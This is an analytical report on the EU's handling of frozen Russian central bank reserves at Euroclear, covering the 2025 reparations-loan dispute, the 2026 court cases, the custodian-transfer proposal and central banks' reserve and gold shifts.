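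If Russia never paid and the ban stayed, no one would have to repay anything. Ukraine would keep the money, the EU would renew its debt to Euroclear Bank every day, and the Bank of Russia would keep a claim that it could not collect. The cost would be the lost interest on the cash. For Russia, the result would be almost the same as confiscation, except that it could still bargain over the claim. Bruegel's *An EU reparations loan is the right way to help Ukraine* (2025) presents this as an advantage because European governments would have a powerful incentive to insist on reparations in any settlement. With €210 billion at stake, they would also have a reason to reject a peace agreement without reparations, even one that Ukraine wanted.

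The danger is that the freeze ends early, perhaps because a court annuls the bans or the Council lifts them under American pressure. The Bank of Russia then asks Euroclear Bank for €100, and Euroclear Bank asks the EU for it. The EU cannot ask Ukraine to repay because Russia has paid no reparations, so it has to call on guarantees from its member states, which bear the loss.

The Commission proposed dividing the guarantees in proportion to national income. Germany would have guaranteed €51.3 billion, France €34 billion, Italy €25.1 billion and Belgium €7.2 billion. The guarantees were voluntary, and Paduano and Tordoir calculated that they would fall €9.2 billion short without Hungary, Slovakia, Czechia, Bulgaria and Malta, which had rejected the plan or asked for alternatives. If Italy also refused, the gap would exceed €34 billion. They suggested that the European Investment Bank, the EU's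 development bank, could fill it. Half of each guarantee would take effect only in 2028, and a government could opt out of that half until the end of 2027.

Even a reliable guarantor might need weeks to raise tens of billions of euros. The Commission had hoped the European Central Bank (ECB) would supply the cash in the meantime. The ECB refused because it judged that the proposal violated its mandate, according to officials cited in The Irish Times' *ECB refuses to provide backstop for €140bn Ukraine loan* (2025). The EU treaties forbid the ECB to finance governments. A Commission spokesperson called such liquidity "a must" and said officials were looking for alternatives, according to European Pravda's *EU comments on European Central Bank's refusal to provide funds to Ukraine* (2025). The proposal published the next day would have let the Commission borrow on the markets to make urgent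 repayments and, if strictly necessary, give Euroclear Bank EU securities to use as collateral.

### Belgium's case

Belgium had supported the freeze and the use of the interest, but its prime minister, Bart De Wever, opposed the loan from October. In a letter to von der Leyen on 27 November he called it "fundamentally wrong", as quoted in European Pravda's *Belgium says reparations loan scheme for Ukraine is "fundamentally wrong"* (2025). Under the plan, all 27 EU countries would benefit from a cheaper way to support Ukraine, but Russia would direct its legal claims at Belgium and Euroclear. Balliauw reports that the Belgian government feared a claim of several hundred billion euros. The Russian money at Euroclear Bank alone equals more than a quarter of Belgium's annual GDP.

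De Wever therefore demanded that every member state share the risk in full, and that other countries disclose what Russian assets they held (Euronews (2025)). French banks, for example, held about €18 billion. Regulation 2025/2600 partly met the second demand by requiring institutions to report the reserves they held to the Commission by 14 March 2026 and to update the figures every three months. The Commission shares this information only with the governments concerned.

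Much of Belgium's worry was about the 1989 investment treaty with the Soviet Union, which now applies to Russia. De Wever called it a "Sword of Damocles", according to *1989 Investment Treaty Complicates EU Plans to Use Russian Assets*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. If Russia won an expropriation case under the treaty, EU courts would ignore the arbitrators' award, but most other countries have signed a UN convention that generally requires their courts to enforce such awards. The Commission wanted member states to end their investment treaties with Russia, but these treaties usually protect existing investments for years after a country leaves them. The proposal allowed for cases that began up to 16 and a half years after it took effect.

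Paduano and Tordoir thought that Belgium exaggerated the threat. Russia had rejected the authority of arbitrators in two recent cases, and its central bank had just sued Euroclear in Moscow, which they took as a sign that it had no better forum. This argument is weak, because a state that boycotts arbitration as a defendant may still use it to sue others. They also argued that any legal risk dated from the freeze in 2022, but the loan would have strengthened Russia's case. Arbitrators are more likely to find expropriation if someone has spent the money than if it is still in an account.

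The treaty's wording is a better reason for doubt. In 2006 a tribunal rejected a claim against Russia by two Belgian investors, partly because it read the treaty as allowing arbitration only about the amount and form of compensation, not about whether an expropriation had occurred. Russia might face the same obstacle, and it would also have to show that a central bank's reserves count as a protected investment. The risk to Belgium was probably small, but the possible loss was enormous, and no other government had offered to take Belgium's place.

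Belgium also worried about Euroclear's stability. Pierre Wunsch, the governor of the National Bank of Belgium, wrote to EU leaders that his bank was concerned about any plan that could affect "the risk profile of Euroclear Bank" (Brussels Signal's *Belgian PM sends scathing letter to von der Leyen* (2025)). Euroclear also sent a warning letter, and the credit rating agency Fitch put the company on watch for a possible downgrade.

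Paduano and Tordoir replied that Euroclear Bank would have time to find the money. Its contracts would excuse a delay caused by events outside its control, EU banking rules count a borrower as in default only after 90 days, and Belgian law does not treat a company as bankrupt merely because it is briefly short of cash. These protections might keep Euroclear Bank out of bankruptcy court, but they would do less to reassure clients who depend on it to settle their trades every day and could start moving their business elsewhere long before the 90 days were up.

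### The case for the loan

Ukraine would have run out of money in the spring of 2026, according to Balliauw. The Commission put Ukraine's needs for 2026 and 2027 at about €136 billion, and American aid had almost stopped. Ukraine could hardly borrow the money on normal terms. Its public debt had grown from less than 50 percent of annual output at the end of 2021 to 85 percent in 2025, or more than 100 percent counting the G7 loans.

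Supporters also thought it fair that Russia, rather than European taxpayers, should pay for the damage it was doing. Germany, Poland and the Nordic and Baltic members were the plan's firmest backers. Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden endorsed it in a joint letter in early December. Most of these countries are close to Russia, and for them the risk of a lawsuit in ten years was small compared with the risk of a Ukrainian defeat. Bruegel similarly argued that a lost war would probably cost Europe much more than the guarantees.

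Merz supported the loan partly for procedural reasons. On 15 December he said that the Council could adopt it by qualified majority under Article 122, while the alternatives, such as joint EU borrowing, needed unanimity, which the EU could not achieve. A Belgian diplomat told Balliauw that Merz was also afraid of asking German taxpayers for more money while the far-right AfD was gaining ground. The loan would not have added to national debts unless the EU called on the guarantees.

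Some supporters feared that if the EU did not use the money soon, the United States and Russia would decide its use. A critic on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) answered that the United States could not seize the assets at Euroclear without the EU's consent. The law already required that consent, and after 12 December the United States could no longer get around the requirement by winning over one government.

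On 7 November a senior Commission official accused Belgian negotiators of opposing the loan because Belgium collected tax on the interest from the frozen reserves, and the Belgians walked out. Belgium does collect that tax, but it had promised the money to Ukraine, so the tax was a poor explanation for its resistance.

### Why leaders chose joint borrowing

The EU leaders who met in Brussels on 18 December probably could not have outvoted Belgium, although Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, had just warned that they could. To block a decision by qualified majority, at least four governments must represent more than 35 percent of the EU's population. Belgium and the six other countries that had rejected the plan or asked for alternatives represented about 23 percent. Adding France, with 15 percent, would have completed the blocking minority, and so would adding a group of smaller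 countries. De Wever had telephoned all his colleagues a week earlier and concluded that he had the votes to block the plan.

During the summit the Commission suddenly accepted most of Belgium's amendments. Balliauw reports that one word of the text remained in dispute, because Belgium wanted a guarantee that was "full and uncapped". Under the Commission's proposal, the EU would reimburse Belgium for losses from arbitration only up to the €210 billion limit of the loan, so Belgium would have had to pay the rest of any larger award. An uncapped guarantee would have moved that risk to the other member states.

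Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni said that her parliament would never approve it. French president Emmanuel Macron, who had stayed out of the argument, then sided with her. Other leaders worried that Russia would retaliate against their companies there. Support for the loan collapsed once other governments had to accept the kind of risk they had asked Belgium to take.

António Costa, who chairs the European Council, had quietly prepared texts for the alternative, joint borrowing. Belgium had wanted this from the start, but the Commission had assumed that Hungary would veto it. Belgian officials asked the Hungarians and learned that Orbán would allow it if Hungary did not have to pay. Costa's version used enhanced cooperation, a procedure that lets some member states act without the rest. After a few hours the leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion for 2026 and 2027, at no cost to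 Hungary, Slovakia or Czechia.

The EU raises this money from investors and backs the debt with its budget headroom, the gap between what it may collect from member states and what it plans to spend. The European Council (2025) recorded that Ukraine would repay the loan only after receiving reparations, and that the Russian assets would stay frozen until then. Ukraine's obligations are therefore much the same as under the rejected reparations loan. The EU, however, now owes bondholders €90 billion whether or not Russia pays reparations. Under the reparations loan, member states would have had to cover the debt only if the freeze ended too soon.

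Using the Russian cash instead of issuing bonds would have saved about €0.9 billion a year in interest, less than it seemed. At an assumed rate of 3 percent, the EU pays €2.7 billion a year on €90 billion of its own bonds. It would have paid Euroclear Bank no interest on the same amount, but the cash would have stopped earning €1.8 billion a year at 2 percent, most of which already went to help Ukraine. Belga's *Belgium attempts to dissuade EU from loaning frozen Russian assets to Ukraine* reported De Wever's argument that joint borrowing could turn out cheaper once governments counted the risks of using the Russian cash, and the small saving makes that a good argument.

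The loan, funded by joint borrowing, required unanimous approval of a change to the EU's long-term budget. Hungary's Orbán vetoed the change in early 2026 during a dispute over a damaged pipeline that carries Russian oil through Ukraine. He gave way only on 23 April, after he had lost an election and Ukraine had made the pipeline usable again.

### How the host state, the union and the custodian shared control

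| Step | Who had to agree | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing the 2022 ban | All 27 governments, every six months | Any one government |
| Ending the 2025 ban | The Commission and a qualified majority | The Commission, or a blocking minority |
| Making Euroclear Bank lend its cash | The Commission and a qualified majority, if Article 122 applied | The Commission, or a blocking minority |
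| Guaranteeing the loan | Each government that took part | Each government, for its own share |

Belgium, the host state, had one vote among 27, and its parliament could not release or spend the money in defiance of EU law. It was still able to block the loan because the plan would work only if other governments promised to cover Belgium's losses, and a majority vote could not force them to. The EU had been able to freeze the reserves with a simple prohibition, at little immediate cost to its members, but to spend them it needed governments willing to repay up to €210 billion if the plan failed.

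Euroclear Bank had even less formal power, since it had no vote and the Commission's plan would have obliged it to lend. Its chief executive, Urbain, publicly opposed the loan in an interview with the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, according to the economist Havrylchyk, who supports using the assets. Governments could compel the company to hand over cash, but they had to listen to it because its other clients, who trusted it with trillions of euros in securities, could lose that trust.

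The leaders asked for more work on the reparations loan and reserved the right to use the Russian assets to repay the €90 billion. If Russia refuses to pay reparations and the leaders try to use the assets, they will again have to decide who covers Belgium's losses.

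## 2026: the court cases and the plan to move the accounts

In December 2025, while EU leaders were arguing about the reparations loan, the Bank of Russia sued Euroclear Bank in Moscow for about €200 billion. It won, and by September 2026 it had also brought three cases in the EU's courts. In August, supporters of using the reserves proposed moving the accounts out of Belgium to get around its objections.

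### The Moscow judgment

The central bank filed its claim for 18.2 trillion roubles at the Moscow Arbitration Court, a state court for commercial disputes. It argued that the freeze was illegal and that Euroclear Bank had deprived it of its cash, its securities and the income on them, according to the Russian news agency Prime. Euroclear Bank replied that it had obeyed EU law. Its lawyers also called the claim inadmissible because only a Belgian court could hear it, as Belga's *Euroclear sues Russian Central Bank in Brussels court* reported.

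Neither argument was likely to succeed in Moscow. A 2020 Russian law lets Russians under foreign sanctions sue at home even if their contract names a foreign court, and Russian judges do not accept EU sanctions as an excuse for not paying. On 15 May 2026 the court granted the claim in full. It awarded the damages in seven currencies, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti, so any total in one currency is a conversion. Politis' *Russia's Central Bank Files Second Challenge at EU Court Over Frozen Assets* gives about $254 billion, and Reuters' *Moscow court rejects Euroclear appeal in frozen assets case, state media reports*, published two months later, gives $233 billion. Both figures are conversions of the rouble total, and the rouble fell between the two reports.

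The central bank applied for immediate enforcement that same month, according to a survey of Belgian practice by Ostrovskis, Cauvin and colleagues (2026) in *Sanctions 2026*. An appeal court upheld the judgment on 16 July, and it took effect. Euroclear Bank filed a complaint with a third court on 24 September and asked it to suspend enforcement, according to Карпенко's *Жалобу Euroclear на взыскание 18,2 трлн рублей по иску Банка России отклонили* (2026). By 6 October the company had asked again for a suspension, according to РАПСИ's *Euroclear вновь просит кассацию приостановить акт о взыскании €200 млрд* (2026). The third court rejected the complaint in a closed session on 22 October.

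Euroclear Bank's lawyers said that day that they would decide separately whether to go to Russia's Supreme Court, and a week later the company reported that it was still contesting the ruling. The Supreme Court would be very unlikely to reverse it, so in practice the judgment is final in Russia. It is still unclear where else it has any force.

### Where Russia could collect

The judgment has no legal effect in the EU for now, because Regulation 2025/2600 forbids courts there to recognise it. Euroclear could therefore say in May that the ruling had not affected its operations or financial position.

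In Russia the central bank can enforce the award at once, but only against what Euroclear Bank has there. In late 2025 that was around €17 billion in securities and cash, nearly all of it held for clients. Seizing all of it would cover less than a tenth of the award. The loss would fall first on Western investors, who would then turn to Euroclear Bank or their governments for compensation. Russia had already seized a smaller sum, about €3 billion, and in 2025 Belgium let Euroclear Bank repay the affected clients from the frozen cash of Russian owners other than the central bank.

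For the rest, Russia needs courts in other countries, and Reuters mentions China, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. The central bank would first have to ask a local court to recognise the judgment. Russia has treaties with China and Kazakhstan under which each side generally recognises the other's civil judgments, but a court can still refuse, for example on public policy grounds. The central bank would then have to find assets there that belong to Euroclear Bank. Most of what the company holds through a foreign depository belongs to its clients, and a court that respected their ownership would not let the central bank seize it. Cash in Euroclear Bank's own name at a local correspondent bank is more exposed to seizure.

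Local governments also have reasons to discourage a seizure that would ruin a depository to satisfy a Russian court order. China's central bank keeps a large part of its reserves in Europe, and Kazakhstan wants foreign investors to buy its bonds, which is much easier if they can hold them through Euroclear. The realistic danger is probably the seizure of a few hundred million or a few billion euros in one country. Euroclear Bank could survive that, but it would encourage other claimants.

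If Russia did collect, Euroclear Bank would have a good argument that it owed the central bank less, because the award compensates the central bank for losing its assets. If the central bank collected €5 billion in Dubai and later got its whole balance back in Brussels, Euroclear Bank would have paid the same €5 billion twice. No court has yet had to decide this.

In June 2026 Euroclear Bank sued Russia's central bank in a Belgian civil court, asking it to block enforcement of the Moscow ruling. A Belgian order would not bind a judge in Almaty, but it could deter international banks and law firms with business in Belgium from helping the central bank. It could also give Euroclear Bank a competing judgment to show to a foreign court.

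### Three challenges in Luxembourg

The central bank has taken its complaints about EU law to the General Court in Luxembourg, which hears challenges to EU measures at first instance. It is entitled to sue there. In 2021 the Court of Justice, which hears appeals from the General Court, ruled that Venezuela could sue over EU sanctions because a foreign state counts as a legal person for this purpose.

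In the first case, T-150/26, the central bank seeks to annul Regulation 2025/2600, which imposes the indefinite freeze. According to O'Kane (2026), in *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*, the bank announced in March that it was challenging the regulation for violating its property rights, its access to justice and its sovereign immunity. The bank also argues that the Council needed a unanimous vote under Article 215 of the EU treaty, the normal basis for economic sanctions.

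The voting argument is the most dangerous for the Council. Article 215 does not itself require unanimity, but it applies only after a foreign policy decision that all the governments have agreed on, so the central bank's point still holds. The Council's defence, set out in the regulation's preamble, is that an economic emergency justified a majority vote under Article 122. The property argument is weaker because the central bank keeps its claim on Euroclear Bank. The regulation also preserves the right to judicial review, which counts against the argument about access to justice. Few governments have ever accepted that immunity prevents a freeze.

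In May the central bank challenged the regulation of 24 February 2026 that governs the EU's €90 billion loan to Ukraine. The regulation reserves the EU's right to draw on the frozen assets for repayment. According to Politis, the central bank complained that this treats its assets "as an element of financial support for a third country". An obvious objection is that the regulation has not moved any Russian money, and the General Court hears only applicants whom a measure directly affects. If the judges agree, they can dismiss the case without deciding whether the EU may use the assets, and the central bank can sue again when the EU tries to use them.

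The September challenge concerns the Moscow judgment. Article 1(28) of Regulation 2026/1848 allows orders forbidding Russian parties to seek recognition of Russian court rulings. The Council adopted the regulation on 23 July, a week after Euroclear Bank lost its appeal. Герцен reports in *ЦБ оспорил в суде ЕС ограничения на признание решений российских судов* that the central bank calls this interference in its case against Euroclear and a disproportionate restriction of its rights. The Council can reply that it had little choice because Russia lets its courts override contracts that send disputes elsewhere. Whether the restriction is proportionate may depend on whether it covers courts outside the EU. If it covers only EU courts, it adds little to the existing ban on recognition. Extending it to courts in China or Kazakhstan would help Euroclear far more but would be harder to defend.

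None of the three cases is known to have reached judgment by December 2026. The General Court usually takes well over a year to decide a case, so it is more likely to rule on the indefinite freeze in 2027 or later.

Russian owners do sometimes win in European courts. Герцен also reports that Belgium's Council of State, its highest administrative court, annulled the Belgian treasury's refusal to unblock assets of BCS Bank, a private Russian bank, because the power to refuse had been unlawfully delegated. The treasury could presumably refuse again if the right official signed the decision, but the ruling is still relevant to T-150/26, which also depends largely on whether the right people voted in the right way.

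### What the Court of Justice decided in June

On 11 June 2026, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-801/24 P, which concerned the National Settlement Depository (NSD), Russia's central securities depository. The court has not yet ruled on the central bank's reserves. Ostrovskis and colleagues connect the NSD case to the immobilised assets because many Russian investors hold securities at Euroclear through the NSD, so the EU's sanctions on the NSD froze their holdings too.

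The NSD wanted the Court to remove it from the sanctions list. The Court refused, holding that a depository can support the Russian government without transferring money to it, by providing the technical basis of the country's financial system. The NSD also argued that a freeze that goes on long enough becomes permanent. The Court rejected this because a freeze is by nature a temporary and reversible precaution.

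That reasoning helps the Council defend the indefinite freeze against the claim that it amounts to expropriation. The help is limited, because the NSD's listing rests on ordinary sanctions that all the governments renew, and the judgment does not decide whether a majority could have imposed a freeze without an end date. The central bank could also quote the reasoning if the EU ever spends the money.

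The judgment was better for the NSD's clients. The Court interpreted an exception in the sanctions rules broadly, so national authorities can return a client's securities as a "payment" due under an older contract. Owners who think the Belgian treasury is too slow or too strict have to complain to Belgian courts.

### What the custodian could lose

At the end of June 2026 Euroclear Bank had a balance sheet of €241 billion, including €202 billion of sanctioned Russian assets. Euroclear estimated the group's core capital, which absorbs losses before any creditor suffers, at €9.2 billion. That is ample by the usual measure under bank rules, which compares capital with assets weighted by the chance that the debtor defaults. Most of the Russian-related cash is on deposit with central banks or in similarly safe places, so the €202 billion counts as only about €7.4 billion of weighted assets. Relative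 to its weighted assets, the group has more than three times as much core capital as many large banks.

But the weights do not cover cases where a law takes the assets but leaves the debts. Losing 5 percent of the Russian-related assets that way would cost about €10 billion, more than all the capital. The table uses the €185 billion that belongs to the central bank's accounts.

| Event | Assets left at Euroclear Bank | Debt left at Euroclear Bank | Effect on €9.2 billion of capital |
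|---|---|---|---|
| The freeze continues | €185 billion | €185 billion | None |
| The EU takes only the assets | none | €185 billion | A loss 20 times as large |
| Assets and debt both leave, and every court accepts it | none | none | None |
| Both leave, but a foreign court makes Euroclear Bank pay €10 billion | none | €10 billion | All of it lost, unless someone reimburses the company |

Urbain, Euroclear's chief executive, discussed much the same possibilities in an interview with Amandine Cloot and Karl De Meyer of the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir*, published on 13 November 2026. The Russian state-owned site ИноСМИ translated it under its own alarmist headline, *Европа как никогда близка к самоубийству* (2026), but the warnings in the text are hers. *Жодного чарівного рішення* (2026), a Ukrainian report by 24 Канал based on Reuters, describes the interview similarly.

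She said that moving the assets without the debts would bankrupt Euroclear. Moving both would be better but still not safe. If the Bank of Russia did not accept the transfer, it would keep demanding its money from Euroclear, which would no longer have the assets to pay with. She therefore wanted guarantees that would let Euroclear pay in that case and that would last at least until the war or Euroclear's obligation to repay ended. She described the central bank's lawsuit as another looming threat.

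Urbain also warned that clients could move money out of Europe. Investors she met had followed the 2025 debate and were asking whether Europe still respected the rule of law. An executive in her position would say this whether or not clients were leaving, and the company's results show no sign that they are. Turnover rose by 12 percent in the first half of 2026, and the investment funds in its custody reached a record €4.5 trillion. But the EU had dropped the plan by then, so these results are weak evidence of what clients would do if it went ahead.

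She described the situation as fully under control and said that the real danger was hasty legislation. In July, the credit rating agency Fitch had confirmed Euroclear's AA rating and judged the legal and liquidity risks from the Russian assets remote for the next 12 to 18 months. So the freeze is expensive to administer but does not threaten the company, as long as nobody separates the two sides of the balance sheet.

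### The plan to change the custodian

In *Why the EU should take custody of the immobilised Russian accounts*, Kramp-Karrenbauer, Loiseau and Dixon (2026) proposed solving this problem by moving both sides together. Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer is a former German defence minister, Nathalie Loiseau is a French member of the European Parliament and former minister for Europe, and Hugo Dixon is a journalist at Reuters. Their paper, dated 28 August, is part of a campaign called The Russian Transfer.

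They start from Ukraine's budget. The Ukrainian government expected to be $78 billion short in 2027, $45 billion of it for defence. More joint borrowing, which the EU had chosen in 2025, would be almost impossible because the EU had nearly used up its budget headroom. That leaves the €210 billion of Russian reserves in the EU. To answer Belgium's complaint that it alone would face the consequences, they propose the following:

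1. The Council adopts a regulation under Article 122, by qualified majority, ordering Euroclear Bank and the other institutions to transfer the Russian accounts to a new EU body, which becomes the custodian.
2. The debts move with the assets, so Euroclear Bank no longer owes the central bank anything.
3. The EU promises to reimburse member states and financial institutions for any losses from the transfer. Governments do not have to give guarantees of their own.
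4. Countries outside the EU are invited to move their Russian accounts to the same body.

Using the money for Ukraine would require a separate decision later.

In the earlier €100 example, the EU body would end up with both the deposit and the debt to the Bank of Russia, and Euroclear Bank with neither. This is better for Euroclear Bank than the reparations loan, which would have left it with the debt.

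To move the accounts to an EU body, the new regulation would have to make an exception to the present ban on any transfer of the central bank's assets. The EU body, rather than Euroclear Bank, would then earn the interest, so Belgium would lose the corporate tax on it. The EU would also have to decide who should hold Euroclear Bank's buffer against Russian claims.

### Whether the transfer would be confiscation

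The three authors argue that moving the accounts would not be confiscation, because the central bank would still own them. This is correct for bonds that have not yet matured, since changing a bond's custodian does not change its owner.

But nearly all of the money is now cash, which the central bank holds as a claim on Euroclear Bank. The transfer would cancel that claim and replace it with a claim on an EU body, without the central bank's consent. In private law, a debtor normally cannot hand its debt to someone else unless the creditor agrees, because the new debtor may be less able or willing to pay. Public law makes exceptions. When a bank is failing, European authorities can move its deposits to another institution without asking the depositors, and this is not usually called confiscation if the depositors can still get their money.

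The transfer alone would pass that test, because the central bank would still have a claim for the same amount, backed by the same cash, and its access to the money would be as restricted as before. That would change if the EU took the second step and lent or gave the money to Ukraine. The central bank's claim would then be on a body that no longer had the cash, and the claim's value would depend on whether the EU was willing to replace it. Because the plan's supporters openly describe the transfer as a first step towards using the funds, arbitrators or judges may consider the two steps together, even if the EU takes them a year apart. La Lettre's *Avoirs russes gelés* (2026), a French report on the lobbying, already describes the campaign as one for seizing the assets.

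The transfer also would not protect Belgium completely, although the proposal promises that it would. The Moscow court awarded damages for what Euroclear Bank did from 2022 onwards, and moving the accounts in 2027 would not undo the award. A claim under the 1989 investment treaty would still name Belgium, because the EU is not a party to the treaty. Private Russian investors have already sent Belgium several notices of dispute, according to press reports that Ostrovskis and colleagues cite, and these do not concern the central bank's accounts.

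### The comparison with Iraq

Kramp-Karrenbauer and colleagues cite as a precedent the transfer of Iraqi state assets to a new account at the New York Fed in 2003. The case shows that governments can move a state's assets to a new custodian without ending its ownership, but the legal basis was very different.

Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, the Security Council's order to transfer the Iraqi money took priority over other treaties, so a bank that obeyed had a defence almost anywhere an Iraqi creditor might sue it. An EU regulation protects Euroclear Bank only in the 27 member states, and Urbain is worried about courts elsewhere, which can ignore it. The Security Council will not issue a similar order for the Russian reserves, because Russia would veto it. No Iraqi government was contesting the transfer, whereas the Bank of Russia is contesting the EU's measures.

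The Afghan Fund, which the proposal does not mention, is in some ways a closer match. The United States moved that money without a Security Council order or the consent of the people running the central bank in Kabul. But it did not recognise those people as a government, whereas no EU government doubts who runs the Bank of Russia. It would be new to transfer a central bank's accounts against its will and without UN authorisation when nobody disputes who runs it.

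### Belgium's answer and the problem of the indemnity

Ostrovskis and colleagues report that in 2026 Belgium still insisted on binding guarantees that others would share the legal and financial risks, and would not support any use of the assets without them. Belgium's foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, joined De Wever in objecting to the campaign. Urbain similarly answered in November that transferring the debts is necessary, but that the company would still need someone to pay if a court refused to accept the transfer.

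The third element of the proposal, the EU's promise to reimburse losses, is meant to meet this demand, but its value depends on where the money would come from. While the new custodian still holds all the cash, keeping the promise would cost the EU little. If a court in Kazakhstan made Euroclear Bank pay €5 billion, the EU could reimburse it from the transferred money and argue that it now owed the Bank of Russia €5 billion less. Once the EU has spent the cash on Ukraine, the reimbursement has to come from its budget, which has almost no headroom left, according to the proposal's own case against more borrowing.

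Avoiding national guarantees is politically attractive because in 2025 each government could refuse to give one. But a large EU indemnity would probably need a unanimous change to the long-term budget, as the €90 billion loan did. A majority could therefore perhaps order the transfer but be unable to fund the indemnity that makes it acceptable to Belgium. The plan's choice of institution to hold the accounts is sensible, but it offers little new on who would pay if the EU spent the money and then had to return it.

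### The position at the end of 2026

The proposal appeared when governments were already returning to the subject. On 27 August, Euronews' *Four EU countries renew push to use Russia's €210bn assets* (2026) reported a new appeal from four member states and linked it to Ukraine's shortage of money and the elections due in 2027. France elects a president that spring, and a government facing voters would rather not ask them for another loan to Ukraine. By early September, Euronews' *Could an EU custodian break the long deadlock on the Russian assets?* (2026) described a new custodian as a possible way to win Belgium over. On 9 October, the Russian state broadcaster's news site Vesti carried a report that the Commission wanted to create a structure to manage the assets.

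The Commission also proposed lending Ukraine a further €45 billion. At November exchange rates, Ukraine's expected gap for 2027 is about €70 billion, so the loan would cover less than two thirds of it even if Ukraine received the whole sum that year. A summit on 27 November failed to settle the matter.

The Russian Transfer had published new proposals ten days before the summit. La Lettre reported that Loiseau and another French member of the European Parliament, Jean-Marc Germain, were waiting to question Euroclear's representatives there. In early December the accounts were still in Belgium, under the same ban. The Commission had until the end of the month to complete its first annual review of the ban.

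## How other reserve holders responded, 2022 to 2026

Opponents of using Russia's frozen reserves had warned that doing so would drive other states to move their own reserves out of Western custody. Since the freeze, central banks have bought gold at more than twice their earlier pace, and some have changed where they keep their assets. But they have also bought euros, even though the European Union froze most of the Russian reserves.

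### Changing the currency, the asset or the place

A central bank that fears an EU freeze can sell its euro bonds and buy dollar bonds through the same Euroclear account, but its reserves would still be in EU custody. If it buys gold instead, it still depends on a foreign custodian unless it keeps the gold at home. It could also hold its euro bonds through a bank in Dubai. An EU regulation would not bind that bank directly, but would still bind the depository that keeps the primary record of the bonds.

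The best public data on reserves cover currencies and gold. Judging whether states are leaving Western custody mainly requires knowing where they hold their assets, and there is much less evidence on that.

### Reserve currencies

The dollar made up 56.7 percent of the world's currency reserves in the second quarter of 2026 and the euro 20.6 percent, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures reported in ПРАЙМ's *Доля евро в резервах мировых центробанков выросла до 20,6%* (2026). The reserves totalled $13.22 trillion, excluding gold, which the IMF counts separately, according to EconoTimes' *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026). The dollar's share was about 59 percent at the end of 2021, but the IMF has since revised its method, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

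The euro's share of reserves rose 0.56 percentage points in a single quarter to its highest level since 2014, above where it stood just before the freeze. The IMF attributed the rise mainly to active purchases.

Currency shares also change when nobody trades. Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz (2025), in *Dollar's Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter*, explain that the IMF converts the value of all reserves into dollars. If a central bank holds $60 and euros worth $40, and the euro rises by 10 percent, the dollar's share falls from 60 to 57.7 percent. They found that an apparent fall in the dollar's share in the second quarter of 2025 almost disappeared after they adjusted for exchange rates.

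A year later, exchange rates probably distorted the figures in the opposite direction. The World Gold Council's *Gold Demand Trends Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the dollar was strengthening in the second quarter of 2026, and a stronger dollar hides sales of dollars by raising the value of those still held. This may be why Bank of America found a larger shift than the IMF's figures show, with reserve managers moving almost one percentage point of their assets from dollars to euros (NEWSru.co.il's *Bank of America* (2026)).

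Only a few months earlier, the EU had made the Russian freeze indefinite and come close to lending out the cash. If this had badly frightened reserve managers, they should have been selling euros. But the EU had stepped back from using the cash, and the managers had other worries. Their main geopolitical concerns were the conflict in the Middle East, unpredictable American foreign policy and energy security, according to *Central banks are riding the wave of persistent volatility* (2026), a survey report from OMFIF, a London research group that studies central banks. Some central banks may buy euros because they distrust Washington, even if they have little confidence in Brussels.

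The IMF figures may also omit part of what states own abroad. Brad Setser and Alex Etra argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026) that the world's dollar reserves have changed little in ten years, while state banks and public pension funds have built up their own foreign assets. China's state banks now hold almost as much in foreign assets as its central bank. A state could therefore appear to be leaving the dollar when it has only moved its dollars to another public institution, which a foreign government can also sanction.

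### Gold purchases

The World Gold Council, an association of gold miners, publishes the most widely used estimates of what central banks buy, net of sales.

| Year | Net purchases by central banks |
|---|---|
| 2021 | about 450 tonnes |
| 2022 | 1,136 tonnes |
| 2023 | about 1,050 tonnes |
| 2024 | about 1,090 tonnes |
| 2025 | 848 to 863 tonnes |
| January to September 2026 | 675 tonnes |

Central banks bought an average of 473 tonnes of gold a year from 2010 to 2021 (FXStreet's *Central bank Gold buying moderated in '25 but remained well-above historical levels* (2026)). The World Gold Council first estimated their 2025 purchases at 863 tonnes and later at 848. Central banks bought 321 tonnes in the third quarter of 2026, 42 percent more than a year before, and the Council expects purchases for the whole year to at least match those of 2025 (RYT9's *WGC เผยธนาคารกลางทั่วโลกซื้อทองคำใน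 Q3/69 มากสุดในรอบเกือบ 2 ปี* (2026)).

Central banks' gold purchases more than doubled in 2022, the year of the freeze, and have stayed high, which fits the prediction. But 2022 was also a year of high inflation and a major war in Europe, and central banks buy gold to protect themselves against both.

Central banks publicly reported only 328 tonnes of gold purchases in 2025, according to Kitco News' *Central banks buy 19t of gold in December* (2026), so the Council's total includes more than 500 tonnes that it estimates without naming a buyer. Among the known buyers since 2022, China bought more than 350 tonnes, Poland 320, Türkiye 220 and India 130, according to European Central Bank figures quoted by The Canary. China has an obvious reason to fear Western sanctions. Poland is in the EU and NATO and wanted the EU to lend Russia's reserves to Ukraine, so it is unlikely to have bought gold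 to escape a European freeze, but it does have reason to prepare for a war with Russia.

### How the gold price changes the shares

Gold's share of reserves has risen much faster than the amount central banks hold. They bought about 4,100 tonnes from 2022 to 2025, adding roughly 12 percent to their holdings. The gold price tripled, from about $1,800 an ounce at the end of 2021 to nearly $5,600 in January 2026, a record reported by CGTN (2026).

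The table shows the two effects separately for a central bank with $100 billion in reserves, a fifth of it gold.

| Event | Currency | Gold | Gold's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, at $1,800 an ounce | $80 billion | $20 billion | 20% |
| It buys 12% more gold, and the price stays the same | $77.6 billion | $22.4 billion | 22% |
| It buys nothing, and the price rises to $5,600 | $80 billion | $62.2 billion | 44% |
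| The price then falls by a quarter | $80 billion | $46.7 billion | 37% |

Buying alone raises gold's share of reserves by two percentage points, and the price increase alone raises it by 24. When gold overtakes a currency in the world's reserves, the change is therefore mostly due to gold's higher price. The last row is realistic too, since gold lost about a quarter of its value between the start of the Iran war in late February 2026 and early November.

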